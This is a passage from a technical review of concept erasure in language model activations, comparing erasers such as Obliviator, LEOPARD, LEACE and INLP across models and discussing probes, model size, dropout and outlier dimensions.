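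In the four-point example, let the similarity of two labels be 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the similarity of two activations is their dot product, HSIC is zero, because this version detects only differences in means. Now use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance). Two points from different classes are always 2 apart, so their similarity is a = exp(−4γ). The two points in each class are √8 apart, so their similarity is a². The formula then gives

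HSIC = (1 − a)²/8

This is positive for every γ above zero, so HSIC with a Gaussian kernel detects the dependence that LEACE misses. More generally, with this kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the activation and label are independent.

A small HSIC value is hard to interpret on its own. HSIC is 0.05 when γ is 0.25 but about 0.00001 when γ is 0.0025, although the label is equally readable in both cases. An eraser could also lower HSIC by shrinking all the activations. Akbari and colleagues guard against this by normalising the activations and setting the kernel's width from the distances between them.

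Obliviator repeats two steps until nonlinear probes are close to the baseline.

1. Train a small neural network to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the concept falls. The loss also rewards a high HSIC with the original activations, the network's current input and, in the supervised version, the task labels.
2. Find functions of the transformed activations that correlate strongly with the information to keep and not at all with the concept. Their outputs become the input to the next round.

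Obliviator's output may have a different width from the original activation. Probes and classifiers can use it, but Avitan and colleagues note that later layers of the language model can't take it as input without further work. Obliviator is therefore better suited to hiding gender from a separate classifier than to testing whether a model relies on gender.

The researchers tested Obliviator on BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B. They attacked each edited representation with three MLPs and seven nonlinear support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. Obliviator brought the classifiers' accuracy close to the baseline both in the original, frozen BERT and in a BERT fine-tuned on the task. The best competing method left 8 to 12 points of leakage in frozen BERT, depending on the data set, and 12 to 14 in fine-tuned BERT. The two experiments also differed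 in whether the erasers had task labels, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the greater leakage.

The last few percentage points of gender-prediction accuracy took the longest to remove. In frozen BERT, erasing gender without profession labels took about eight minutes, two-thirds of which were spent lowering accuracy from 60% to the baseline. In fine-tuned BERT it took 73 minutes, about 71 of which were spent lowering accuracy from 63% to the baseline. An eraser that stops when leakage first looks small may therefore still have most of its running time left.

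### Are more capable models easier to erase?

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator kept more profession accuracy at a given level of gender leakage in Llama and DeepSeek than in BERT, while GPT-2 and BERT gave similar results. They suggest that more capable models represent concepts such as gender and profession more separately. If so, erasing a concept completely should reduce task accuracy less as models improve.

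The four models differ in many other ways, some of which could also affect the result.

| Model | Activation width | How one vector represents a text | Obliviator's cutoff for keeping functions | Result compared with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | special first token | 10⁻⁴ | – |
| GPT-2 | 768 | average over tokens | 10⁻⁴ | about the same |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 2,048 | average over tokens | 10⁻⁵ | better |
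| DeepSeek-LLM 7B Chat | 4,096 | average over tokens | 10⁻⁵ | better |

Averaging over tokens is probably not the cause, since GPT-2 also uses it and shows no improvement. Width can't be ruled out, because the two models that did better, Llama and DeepSeek, are much wider. The cutoff can't be ruled out either, because with the lower value more functions remain after the second step, which could preserve more information about profession. Llama and DeepSeek were also trained on much more text and then trained further as assistants. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern without gender and profession being stored more separately.

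Results from other researchers don't support the idea that erasure improves steadily with model capability. Avitan and colleagues ran Obliviator on gender, limiting the loss of profession accuracy to three points. It left 6.6 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B, 8.9 in the 1.5B version and 14.3 in the 3B version, so on this measure erasure became harder with size, at least within that family. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also includes new runs of Obliviator. On BERT, with gender accuracy near 56%, profession accuracy was about 56% when the eraser had no profession labels and 61% when it had them. On DeepSeek, with gender accuracy at 57%, profession accuracy ranged from about 50% to 70%. If the low end is again the version without labels and the high end the version with them, profession accuracy was higher on DeepSeek than on BERT only when the eraser had labels.

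The trade-off also depends on the data. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased race from tweets, using dialect as a stand-in, while trying to preserve sentiment. They used one model, DeepMoji, and changed only how strongly dialect and sentiment were associated in the sample. With race accuracy reduced to 55%, sentiment accuracy was 74.5% in the balanced sample, but 57.8% when four-fifths of the happy tweets were in one dialect and four-fifths of the sad ones were in the other. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same texts, because the sample alone can shift sentiment accuracy by about 17 points.

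The results of two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, vary even more between models. Both are neural networks trained to spread out the activations within each concept class. They reduced profession accuracy almost to chance on GPT-2 but preserved much more of it on BERT. The two models have the same width and similar capability, so neither width nor capability explains the drop on GPT-2. Tuning may be the cause, since methods that train a network can fail on activations with an unfamiliar scale or shape.

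### The cost depends on the eraser

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduce LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same in every class. It compares the distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based measure that, like HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, is zero only when they match exactly. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A second version, cascaded LEOPARD, applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because the distribution-matching search is poor at removing strong linear signals.

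In the four-point example, an ideal search that keeps one dimension would delete either the first or the second coordinate. On BERT, by contrast, cascaded LEOPARD had to delete 618 of the 768 dimensions to bring a nonlinear probe's gender accuracy down to 55.9%, whereas linear guardedness requires deleting one. The remaining 150 dimensions still gave 65.5% profession accuracy, compared with 80.0% before erasure. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced both gender and profession accuracy to 54.1%.

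LEOPARD did well on GloVe too, where binary gender accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8% with 125 dimensions kept. It did worse than FaRM and KRaM at hiding race in tweets. After cascaded LEOPARD with 15 dimensions kept, race accuracy was 57.2% and sentiment accuracy 70.2%, while the two older methods reached 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the weaker result to the limits of projections when a concept is stored nonlinearly.

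*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) drops the restriction to projections and adds a theorem about when nonlinear erasure is complete. Its eraser is an autoencoder, two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an activation into a code of 512 numbers. The decoder tries to reconstruct the activation from the code and the true concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. Training lowers both the reconstruction error and the HSIC between code and label.

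The theorem assumes that a concept C and some other information U, independent of C, together determine the activation X, and that different combinations give different activations. If the code Z is exactly independent of C and the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, then Z contains all the information in U. No other deterministic function of X that is independent of C can retain more. The proof is short. Because Z is a function of X and independent of C, the information that Z carries about X is

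I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The first term is the uncertainty about the activation once the concept is known, and no eraser can change it. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the code is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes this second term zero, which maximizes the information.

The second coordinate in the four-point example is such a code. It is independent of the label, and multiplying it by the label recovers the first coordinate. The four points carry two bits of information, one in the label and the other in the code.

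Exact independence by itself protects against every classifier, and the theorem mainly adds that nothing else is lost. The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in real models. Training guarantees neither exact independence nor perfect reconstruction, and the assumption about U fails when the concept is correlated with information worth keeping, as gender is with profession in Bias in Bios. In a simulation, a probe stayed near chance even as this correlation grew stronger, and the code lost only the information tied to the concept. This result is encouraging about what happens when the assumption fails, but the simulated activations had only 16 dimensions.

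The table compares the nonlinear erasers on BERT and Bias in Bios, where always guessing the more common gender scores about 54%.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | the same |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | the same |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | the same |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
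| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | the same |
| Autoencoder, no profession labels | about 56% | about 74% | the same |

The two sources used different probes and data splits, so only large differences between their results are informative, given that the model and task are the same. Hiding gender from nonlinear probes seemed to lower BERT's profession accuracy by about 24 points with Obliviator, but by about 6 with the autoencoder. Because the loss was three-quarters smaller with a different eraser on the same model and task, it can't be read as a diagnostic of what a particular model has learned, which is how Akbari and colleagues treat the trade-off. At best, the loss is an upper limit on how entangled gender and profession are in the model.

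The autoencoder also beat Obliviator on the other three models. Its profession accuracy was about 70% on GPT-2, 76% on DeepSeek and 81% on Llama. At those points, gender accuracy was 58% on GPT-2, 57% on DeepSeek and 63% on Llama. Part of Llama's higher profession accuracy may come from less complete erasure, so these figures don't show which model is easiest to erase.

### When a probe at chance is wrong

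Even a nonlinear probe can miss information that is present but hard to learn. Akbari and colleagues found this when they tested a simplified version of Obliviator with one four-layer network and no repeated rounds. MLP probes scored at chance on its output, which would normally count as complete erasure, but a support vector machine recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. MLPs reached similar accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions.

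For this reason they also measure accuracy on the probe's own training data. A flexible network can usually memorise its training examples if the classes occupy even slightly different places. As Obliviator ran on BERT, the training accuracy of a five-layer MLP fell almost to chance along with its test accuracy. This is stronger evidence than test accuracy alone because it suggests that the two classes overlap. But the result covers only one network, and a flexible enough classifier could memorise almost any finite sample in so many dimensions.

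An edit that maps different activations to different outputs removes no information, because someone who knows the formula can undo it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tests this with toxicity in Qwen2.5 7B. A fresh probe recovered toxicity from the unedited activations with 86.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. After an affine edit that matches the means and covariances of the two classes, accuracy fell to 71.3%, about what the topic of the text alone would give. When the researchers reversed the edit and trained another probe, accuracy rose to 84.9%. The autoencoder's version of the edit has no inverse, because it passes through a code of only 512 numbers, and probe accuracy stayed at 77.1%. The reversible edit would therefore have looked like the better eraser if the researchers had only probed the edited activations.

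## Model size and width: erasing a concept inside a running model

Refitted probes measure the information an edit leaves in the activations, but not the edit's effect on the model's output. The largest comparison of outputs covered seven models with part of speech erased, and the damage did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased at only one layer, because they are nonlinear. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at the input to every layer.

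1. Record the activations that enter the first layer for a sample of labelled text.
2. Fit an eraser to them and apply it.
3. Run the first layer on the edited activations.
4. Fit a new eraser to the activations that enter the second layer, apply it, and run that layer.
5. Continue to the last layer and keep all the erasers.

The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, as *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) explains when applying the method to speech recognition. If all the erasers are fitted to the unedited model, they may therefore remove the wrong directions.

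For example, suppose the label z is +1 or −1 and the first layer receives the activations (x₁, x₂, z, 0), where x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 and x₁x₂ = z. The layer multiplies the first two coordinates, adds the third and writes the result into the fourth. In the unedited model, the second layer then receives (x₁, x₂, z, 2z), and an eraser fitted there removes the direction (0, 0, 1, 2).

When both erasers are on, the first deletes the third coordinate, leaving (x₁, x₂, 0, 0). The layer still multiplies x₁ by x₂, so the second layer's input is (x₁, x₂, 0, z) before erasure. The second eraser turns this into (x₁, x₂, −0.4z, 0.2z), from which a linear probe can recover the label perfectly. Sequential fitting would have deleted the signal in the fourth coordinate.

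Even then, scrubbing guarantees only that each layer's input is linearly guarded on the fitting data. The first layer in the example can still compute z from x₁ and x₂ and use it before the next eraser acts.

Scrubbing is practical with LEACE because each eraser removes little. According to *LEACE*, INLP does so much damage at each layer that applying it to several layers turns the output into gibberish. The main drawback of LEACE scrubbing is the storage it needs, up to 500 GB of saved activations in the largest runs. Recomputing the activations avoids this storage but makes the total computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

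### Part of speech in seven models

In the *LEACE* experiment, researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from four Pythia models and three LLaMA models. For each family, they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text similar to its training data and tested them on about the same number of additional tokens. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. Even the widest model had hundreds of fitting tokens per dimension, so sampling error should matter much less here than in most of the probing experiments.

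The control removed a random subspace of the same rank at each layer. The researchers also repeated the scrubbing with SAL, which removes the same number of directions but uses orthogonal projection. The last baseline predicted each token from its overall frequency alone.

The unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and an increase of one bit means the model gives each byte, on average, half the probability it did before. The last two columns show the change from the unedited model.

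| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only | Increase, LEACE | Increase, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 | 1.89 | 2.63 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 | 2.93 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 | 2.58 | 4.07 |
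| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.04 | 2.55 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 | 1.18 | 2.60 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 2.54 |

For a typical four-byte word, LEACE lowers the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 18 in LLaMA 7B and about 3,400 in Pythia 6.9B. Erasing random subspaces has almost no effect except in the smallest model.

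In the LLaMA models, the increase under LEACE grows with model size, from 1.04 to 1.34 bits. The larger models also have more layers (32, 40 and 60), so scrubbing edits them more often, which could also explain the growth. In Pythia, the increase falls, nearly doubles and then falls again as model size increases.

The increase differs more between model families than between LLaMA sizes. Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, yet the increase is 2.93 bits in Pythia and 1.04 in LLaMA, so something other than size, width or depth must be responsible. The two models differ in training data, test text and how they normalise activations, and the experiment can't separate these. Avitan and colleagues probed 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and also found larger differences between families than between sizes.

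The apparent trend with model size also depends on the erasure method. Under SAL, the increase is about the same across the LLaMA models and grows steadily with size in Pythia, which is the reverse of the pattern under LEACE. If either trend reflected how strongly larger models depend on part of speech, it should appear with both methods.

SAL does more damage than LEACE in all seven models, by 0.60 to 1.51 bits. *LEACE* attributes this to the loss of other useful features and concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. That is convincing, but the figures for LEACE probably overestimate it too, at least for Pythia.

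A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still do at least as well as the frequency baseline, which predicts tokens according to how common they are and scores 2.66 on the Pythia text. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than that. They are making confident wrong predictions, presumably because their layers receive activations unlike any in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit.

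The LLaMA figures are easier to interpret because they stay below the baseline. LEACE removes 47% of LLaMA 7B's advantage over token frequencies, 53% of the 13B model's and 59% of the 30B model's. Some of this loss may still come from general disturbance to the model.

Only the random control changes consistently with model size. In Pythia, the damage it does falls from 0.09 bits at 160M parameters to 0.01 bits at 12B. A fixed number of directions is a smaller share of a wider space, so passing this control is weaker evidence in a wider model.

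A control concept would be more informative. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) includes one. After scrubbing syntax from a transformer, the researchers tested how well it translated single content words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax, and performance fell only slightly. They also used linear probes to confirm that the syntactic labels were gone from the last layer of the encoder. The part-of-speech experiment has no comparable test of what the seven models could still do.

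### Refitting the probe

Many studies use a simpler intervention, deleting a probe's direction at one layer and then running the model. They take a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither a drop nor the lack of one is evidence about whether the model needs the concept unless a refitted probe also fails to detect it.

Jiang used formal tasks whose answers are known exactly. In parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd. In bracket depth, it reports how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10. In a third task, it tracks the product of a series of permutations.

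The smaller networks had four layers of width 128 and learned the tasks from scratch. To compare them with wider models, Jiang fine-tuned Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, both of width 768, with new input and output layers for these two tasks. Mamba is a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

In these experiments, the erased concept is the answer the model has learned to give. Removing it shortly before the output should harm the model's performance, so the results are weak evidence of how much an ordinary language model depends on gender or part of speech. They are more useful as a test of the erasure method.

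After INLP removed one direction from the small networks, a refitted probe came within two points of its original accuracy (on a scale from chance to perfect) in 58 of 60 runs. In the transformer trained on bracket depth, the refitted probe was still perfect, although the model lost close to a third of its task accuracy. The model had depended on the removed direction, but the information was still available in others.

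Jiang then ran INLP for up to 256 rounds on the fine-tuned models. The table gives averages over four fine-tuning runs. Relative loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the edit eliminated. The random edits removed the same number of directions as INLP.

| Task | Model | Directions removed | Refitted probe (chance) | Relative loss, INLP | Relative loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
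| Parity | Pythia 160M | 140 | 53.8% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba 130M | 255 | 63.5% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia 160M | 256 | 42.0% (9.1%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba 130M | 256 | 49.2% (9.1%) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, INLP did far more harm than random deletion, although results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for Pythia was 0.35). On bracket depth, randomly deleting a third of the layer was enough to destroy 42% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy, so much of INLP's effect there may have nothing to do with bracket depth.

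Only four of the 16 runs, all on parity, reached chance after removing up to 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the damage complete erasure would do. They may not be lower bounds, because INLP's later rounds also remove useful information other than the concept, and a complete eraser that made a smaller edit could do less harm.

One of the small networks, a Mamba, gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions with INLP lowered the probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, but the model lost no accuracy. This happened at the last of its four layers, where little computation remains before the output. The probe may have missed a signal that the output layer could still use, so even chance accuracy from a refitted probe doesn't prove that the concept has been erased.

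### More copies or inefficient directions?

Jiang attributes the high counts to a layer of width 768 storing the answer much more redundantly than one of width 128. If that were true in general, concepts would be harder to erase from larger models. The other explanation is that INLP removes inefficient directions and has to remove more of them in a wider layer.

Jiang illustrates redundancy with an activation (y, y), which contains the label twice. If a probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe recovers the label from the second coordinate. But the difference between the class means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). Removing the mean difference erases the label in the same way for any number of copies.

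The rank bound shows that removing one direction is enough to erase parity at any width, and removing ten is enough for the 11 bracket depths. Linear erasure therefore needs far fewer than the 140 or 256 directions INLP removed, most of which result from how INLP chooses directions.

Redundancy may still contribute to the number of rounds INLP needs. INLP needs more rounds when the class means differ along many axes with unequal variances, and a wider layer has room for more such axes. Estimation error also adds rounds. Because all of these affect the count, it can't be used to measure how many copies of the concept a model keeps.

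The variance of the removed directions also supports the inefficiency explanation. In the fine-tuned Mamba, the activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%. That fits a direction with little noise, like the classifier's direction in the earlier two-coordinate example.

The comparison between widths is weak. On parity, INLP removed an average of 96 directions from the small transformer and 140 from Pythia, whose layer is six times as wide. Some runs in both models hit their limit, so the number needed to erase the concept may be higher. The limit was 100 directions in the small transformer, or 78% of its width of 128, and 256 in Pythia, or 33% of its width of 768. With a proportionally smaller limit, fewer runs would reach chance in the wider models even if they stored the concept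 no more redundantly. The models also differ in depth and training.

A better test would fit LEACE to the same activations, refit a probe on new examples and run the model. For parity, the random control would then remove one direction instead of up to 256 and would do almost no harm. Jiang's experiments don't include LEACE or mean projection, so they don't show how much these models lose when little besides the concept is removed.

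### The choice of layer can create a size effect

Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia 410M on bracket depth and deleted one probe direction at a time, layer by layer. This model has about 2.5 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M, but its width of 1,024 is only a third larger. The table compares the relative loss at two layers of each model, with standard deviations over four runs.

| Model | Loss where the probe is most accurate | Largest loss at any layer |
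|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 18.6% ± 3.9 (layer 11) | 30.2% ± 19.0 (layer 7) |
| Pythia 410M | 3.8% ± 4.5 (layer 22) | 21.2% ± 23.0 (layer 9) |

A researcher who edited each model at the layer where the probe is most accurate would find that the effect drops fivefold as models get larger. At the most sensitive layers, the difference between model sizes is well within the variation between runs, and Jiang sees no size trend.

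The effect of erasure in BERT also depends on the layer. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, LEACE shrank the distance between sentences that differ only in negation by about 3% at layers 3 and 6, a third of its effect at layer 11. Yet erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on an inference test from 59% to 45.7%, while erasing it at deeper layers slightly raised accuracy on average. So an edit doesn't necessarily do the most harm at the layers where it changes the activations most, and comparing two models at one relative depth could be misleading.

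### Verb number in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Researchers can also measure erasure using the model's own predictions instead of a probe. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for verb number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". They used LEACE to find one direction in the final activations, then measured how much the rest of the activation still revealed about whether the model would choose a singular or a plural verb.

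A direct measurement would mislead because other features correlate with grammatical number. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb is coming then reveals its number, even if the eraser has removed number. The researchers break this correlation in four steps.

1. Sample text from the model and save its final activations.
2. Split each activation into its component along the number direction and everything else.
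3. Combine the "everything else" part of one activation with number components drawn at random from others.
4. Calculate how much the first part still reveals about the number of the verb the model predicts.

The result is an erasure ratio, which is 1 if the rest of the activation contains no information about the concept and 0 if it contains as much as the whole activation. A second grammatical concept came from French adjectives.

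| Model | Concept | Erasure ratio | Ratio with correlations left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | verb number | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | verb number | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |
| French GPT-2 | grammatical gender | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.49 ± 0.08 |

Llama 2 7B has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 large and is more than three times as wide, but the ratios for verb number are nearly the same. The comparison is fairly clean because the concept and method are the same for both models, although the researchers measured each model on text it had generated itself. It also covers only two models, which differ in many ways besides size.

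However, Guerner and colleagues mention that smaller English GPT-2 models did notably worse in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. They also blame the French result on the model, which is smaller and had less training data. They may be right, but the language and the concept were also different.

About a quarter of the information on verb number survived in both English models. The researchers can't tell whether correlated features caused LEACE to remove a slightly wrong direction or whether the models also encode number nonlinearly. The output layer, a softmax over many tokens, could use a nonlinear encoding.

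The direction strongly affects the output. When the researchers replaced the component along it with one from a singular or plural context, both models chose the matching verb almost as reliably as the unedited models chose the correct one. This intervention failed for French gender.

LEACE was less consistent on opinions in restaurant reviews. The erasure ratios for food, service, noise and ambiance ranged from 0.29 to 0.84 across the same two English models, so the similar results for verb number may not extend to other concepts.

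### Sentiment in Pythia

Pythia would be the natural family for a test of size, but *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports deleting a sentiment direction from every token at every layer only in Pythia 2.8B. The researchers kept only film reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. After the deletion it fell to 62%, where guessing would score 50%, and the model's average preference for the right label over the wrong one fell by 71%. Deleting random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

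They found the direction with distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction that most changes the output when a positive and a negative text swap their coordinates along it. A direction found this way is well suited to influencing the model, but erasing it doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. The remaining 12 points above chance could therefore come from sentiment that the edit left behind.

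The model also stores sentiment at punctuation marks. Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the effect of deleting it everywhere. An eraser applied only to words like "wonderful" and "awful" would miss these copies.

In Pythia 1.4B, Tigges and colleagues exchanged coordinates at one layer instead of deleting them. Using the direction from their search flipped 53.5% of predictions on real reviews, compared with 17.4% for the mean difference and 16.8% for a linear classifier's weights. Searching for two directions flipped 49.0%, and searching for three flipped 39.4%.

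The mean difference and the classifier gave similar results for sentiment, but methods differed widely for gender in GPT-2. In the smallest GPT-2, the mean-difference and classifier directions for sentiment had a cosine similarity of 0.99. In the largest, the classifier's and R-LACE's gender directions had a similarity of 0.6. Model size is a poor explanation for this difference, because the concepts, layers and training examples also differ. The sentiment directions came from only about 60 adjectives. With so few examples in 768 dimensions, a penalty on large weights can pull a classifier's direction towards the mean difference.

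Tigges and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2, but only on how well the activations of positive and negative words form separate clusters. On held-out adjectives, the clusters matched sentiment almost perfectly at most layers in every size. Sentiment is therefore easy to read in all four models, but the comparison doesn't measure how much worse each model would perform if a researcher erased it. Measuring that also requires a task that every model can do, which limits how small the models can be. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest that could handle the researchers' harder test, which used short stories about two people with opposite tastes.

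## Dropout: does it spread a concept over more directions?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout and EleutherAI trained Pythia without it, so dropout is another possible reason erasure results differ between model families. At GPT-2's dropout rate of 0.1, a layer that reads gender from a single coordinate loses that information about one time in ten during training. A network with copies of the information in other coordinates would lose it less often. If dropout leads networks to keep such copies, removing one direction should leave the other copies in place. That would explain why GPT-2's pronouns hardly changed when a researcher deleted a gender classifier's direction.

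### The penalty that dropout adds

Dropout's effect is easy to calculate for a linear unit that predicts a target y as a weighted sum of inputs, **w** · **x**, and learns by minimising squared error. Dropout sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p, which keeps each input's average value the same.

1. Each input is in effect multiplied by a random factor, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The factor has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p).
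2. The average prediction is therefore still **w** · **x**. Because the factors are independent, the prediction's variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²xᵢ².
3. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance.

Averaged over the data, the loss is

E[(y − **w** · **x**)²] + (p/(1 − p)) Σ wᵢ² E[xᵢ²]

The second term penalizes relying heavily on any one input. Suppose two coordinates both contain the label, which is +1 or −1. At p = 0.1, p/(1 − p) is 0.111. A unit that uses only the first coordinate, with weights (1, 0), has a penalty of 0.111. A unit with weights (0.5, 0.5) makes the same average prediction with a penalty of 0.056. With k copies, the lowest penalty for that prediction is 0.111/k. Shrinking the weights reduces the loss a little further, to 0.100 with one copy and 0.053 with two, so using both copies still gives a lower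 loss.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, doesn't favour copies the way dropout does. Suppose an earlier layer writes the label into k coordinates with a weight of 1/√k each, and a later layer reads each coordinate with the same weight. The squared weights in the two layers add up to 2 whatever k is, while the dropout penalty falls as 1/k. Training with weight decay but no dropout therefore lacks this incentive to spread the label over more coordinates.

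### Why one direction is still enough

These copies occupy different coordinates, but removing the mean difference still erases all of them at once for linear probes. The rank bound holds for any set of activations, so dropout can't change it.

Dropout can change the number of directions INLP removes. Extra copies of a concept don't raise this number by themselves, because INLP needs more rounds only if some copies are noisier than others. Dropout could also encourage a copy that only a nonlinear probe can read, such as one encoded in the product of two coordinates, and LEACE would not remove it. Dropout could also change how the model responds to an edit, because layers that read several copies should be less sensitive to losing one.

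Even the incentive to use more coordinates is weaker in a transformer than in the linear unit, because dropout usually acts on what each layer adds to the residual stream, not on the running total. If two layers each write half of the label into the same coordinate, dropout removes the two halves independently, so the penalty falls by half, as it does with two coordinates. The network becomes more robust without using another coordinate or direction.

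### The GPT-Neo check

The author of the GPT-2 experiment tested the dropout explanation by repeating the experiment on GPT-Neo 125M, and the gap between methods appeared again.

The author thought that EleutherAI had trained GPT-Neo without dropout, and three sources on Hugging Face together make this very likely. The derived model's configuration supports it. The training settings for a small model from the same codebase, *gpt3 PAR small 256*, set every dropout rate to zero. The *GPT-Neo* documentation gives zero as the default dropout rate for the residual stream.

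The gap therefore doesn't require dropout, as the GloVe results and the two-coordinate example suggested, but dropout could still make it larger. The write-up gives no accuracy figures for GPT-Neo. Comparing it with GPT-2 would be a poor test of dropout anyway, because the GPT-2 in the experiment has about 12 times as many parameters and GPT-Neo restricts attention to nearby tokens in every second layer.

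In GPT-Neo, R-LACE found a direction with extremely large activations, and removing it damaged the model's writing on every subject, not just gender. The author didn't know whether this was related to dropout.

### A likely cause: outlier dimensions

Many transformers have a few outlier dimensions, coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest, and deleting them greatly harms their predictions. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling these dimensions badly degrades BERT's word predictions, although this changes less than 0.001% of the weights. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen dimensions has almost no effect. *LLM.int8()* (2022) finds outliers in only six dimensions of a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Across the models it examines, removing the outlier dimensions, of which there are at most seven, cut the average probability of the top prediction from about 40%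 to 20%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600% to 1,000%.

R-LACE could select such a dimension even if it contained no information about gender. Suppose an outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and the same true mean for both genders, while an ordinary dimension has a standard deviation of 1 and gender means that differ by 1. With 500 texts per gender, the sample means on the outlier dimension will typically differ by about 100 × √(2/500), or 6.3, by chance. The estimated mean difference might then be (6, 1), which points mostly along the outlier dimension.

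Rank-one R-LACE, solved exactly, removes this estimated mean difference by orthogonal projection. The average squared change in the activations would be about 9,700, almost all of it along the outlier. With LEACE it would be only about 46, because the amount LEACE subtracts depends mainly on the ordinary coordinate. Both edits make the class means equal in the sample, but R-LACE would largely wipe out a dimension that the rest of the model may need.

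The outlier coordinate may also contain a real difference between the genders. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outliers in BERT-like models to how often tokens occur in the training text. "He" is more common than "she" in most English text, so a coordinate that varies with token frequency could differ between sentences about men and women. Either explanation would account for the damage in GPT-Neo. Repeating the experiment with LEACE, or with R-LACE after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, would test both explanations.

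### Does dropout create outliers?

Comparisons between released models don't settle whether dropout causes outliers. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that GPT-2 has by far the largest outliers of the models it examines and that Pythia has far fewer outlier dimensions than the BERT-like models. Dropout could explain this, since GPT-2 and BERT used it and Pythia didn't. But ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT released without dropout, also has far more outlier dimensions than Pythia.

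A controlled experiment found no clear effect of dropout. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one training choice at a time. They wanted to know why some models lose accuracy under quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarser format to save memory. Large outliers make quantisation harder because they stretch the range the rounded numbers must cover.

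The table shows the four dropout rates. A dimension counts as an outlier if its values are consistently more than four standard deviations above the token's average. The last column gives the average relative change in task scores after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Dropout | Outlier dimensions | Average task score before rounding | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 65.9 | +0.32% |
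| 0.1 | 2 | 65.0 | +0.31% |
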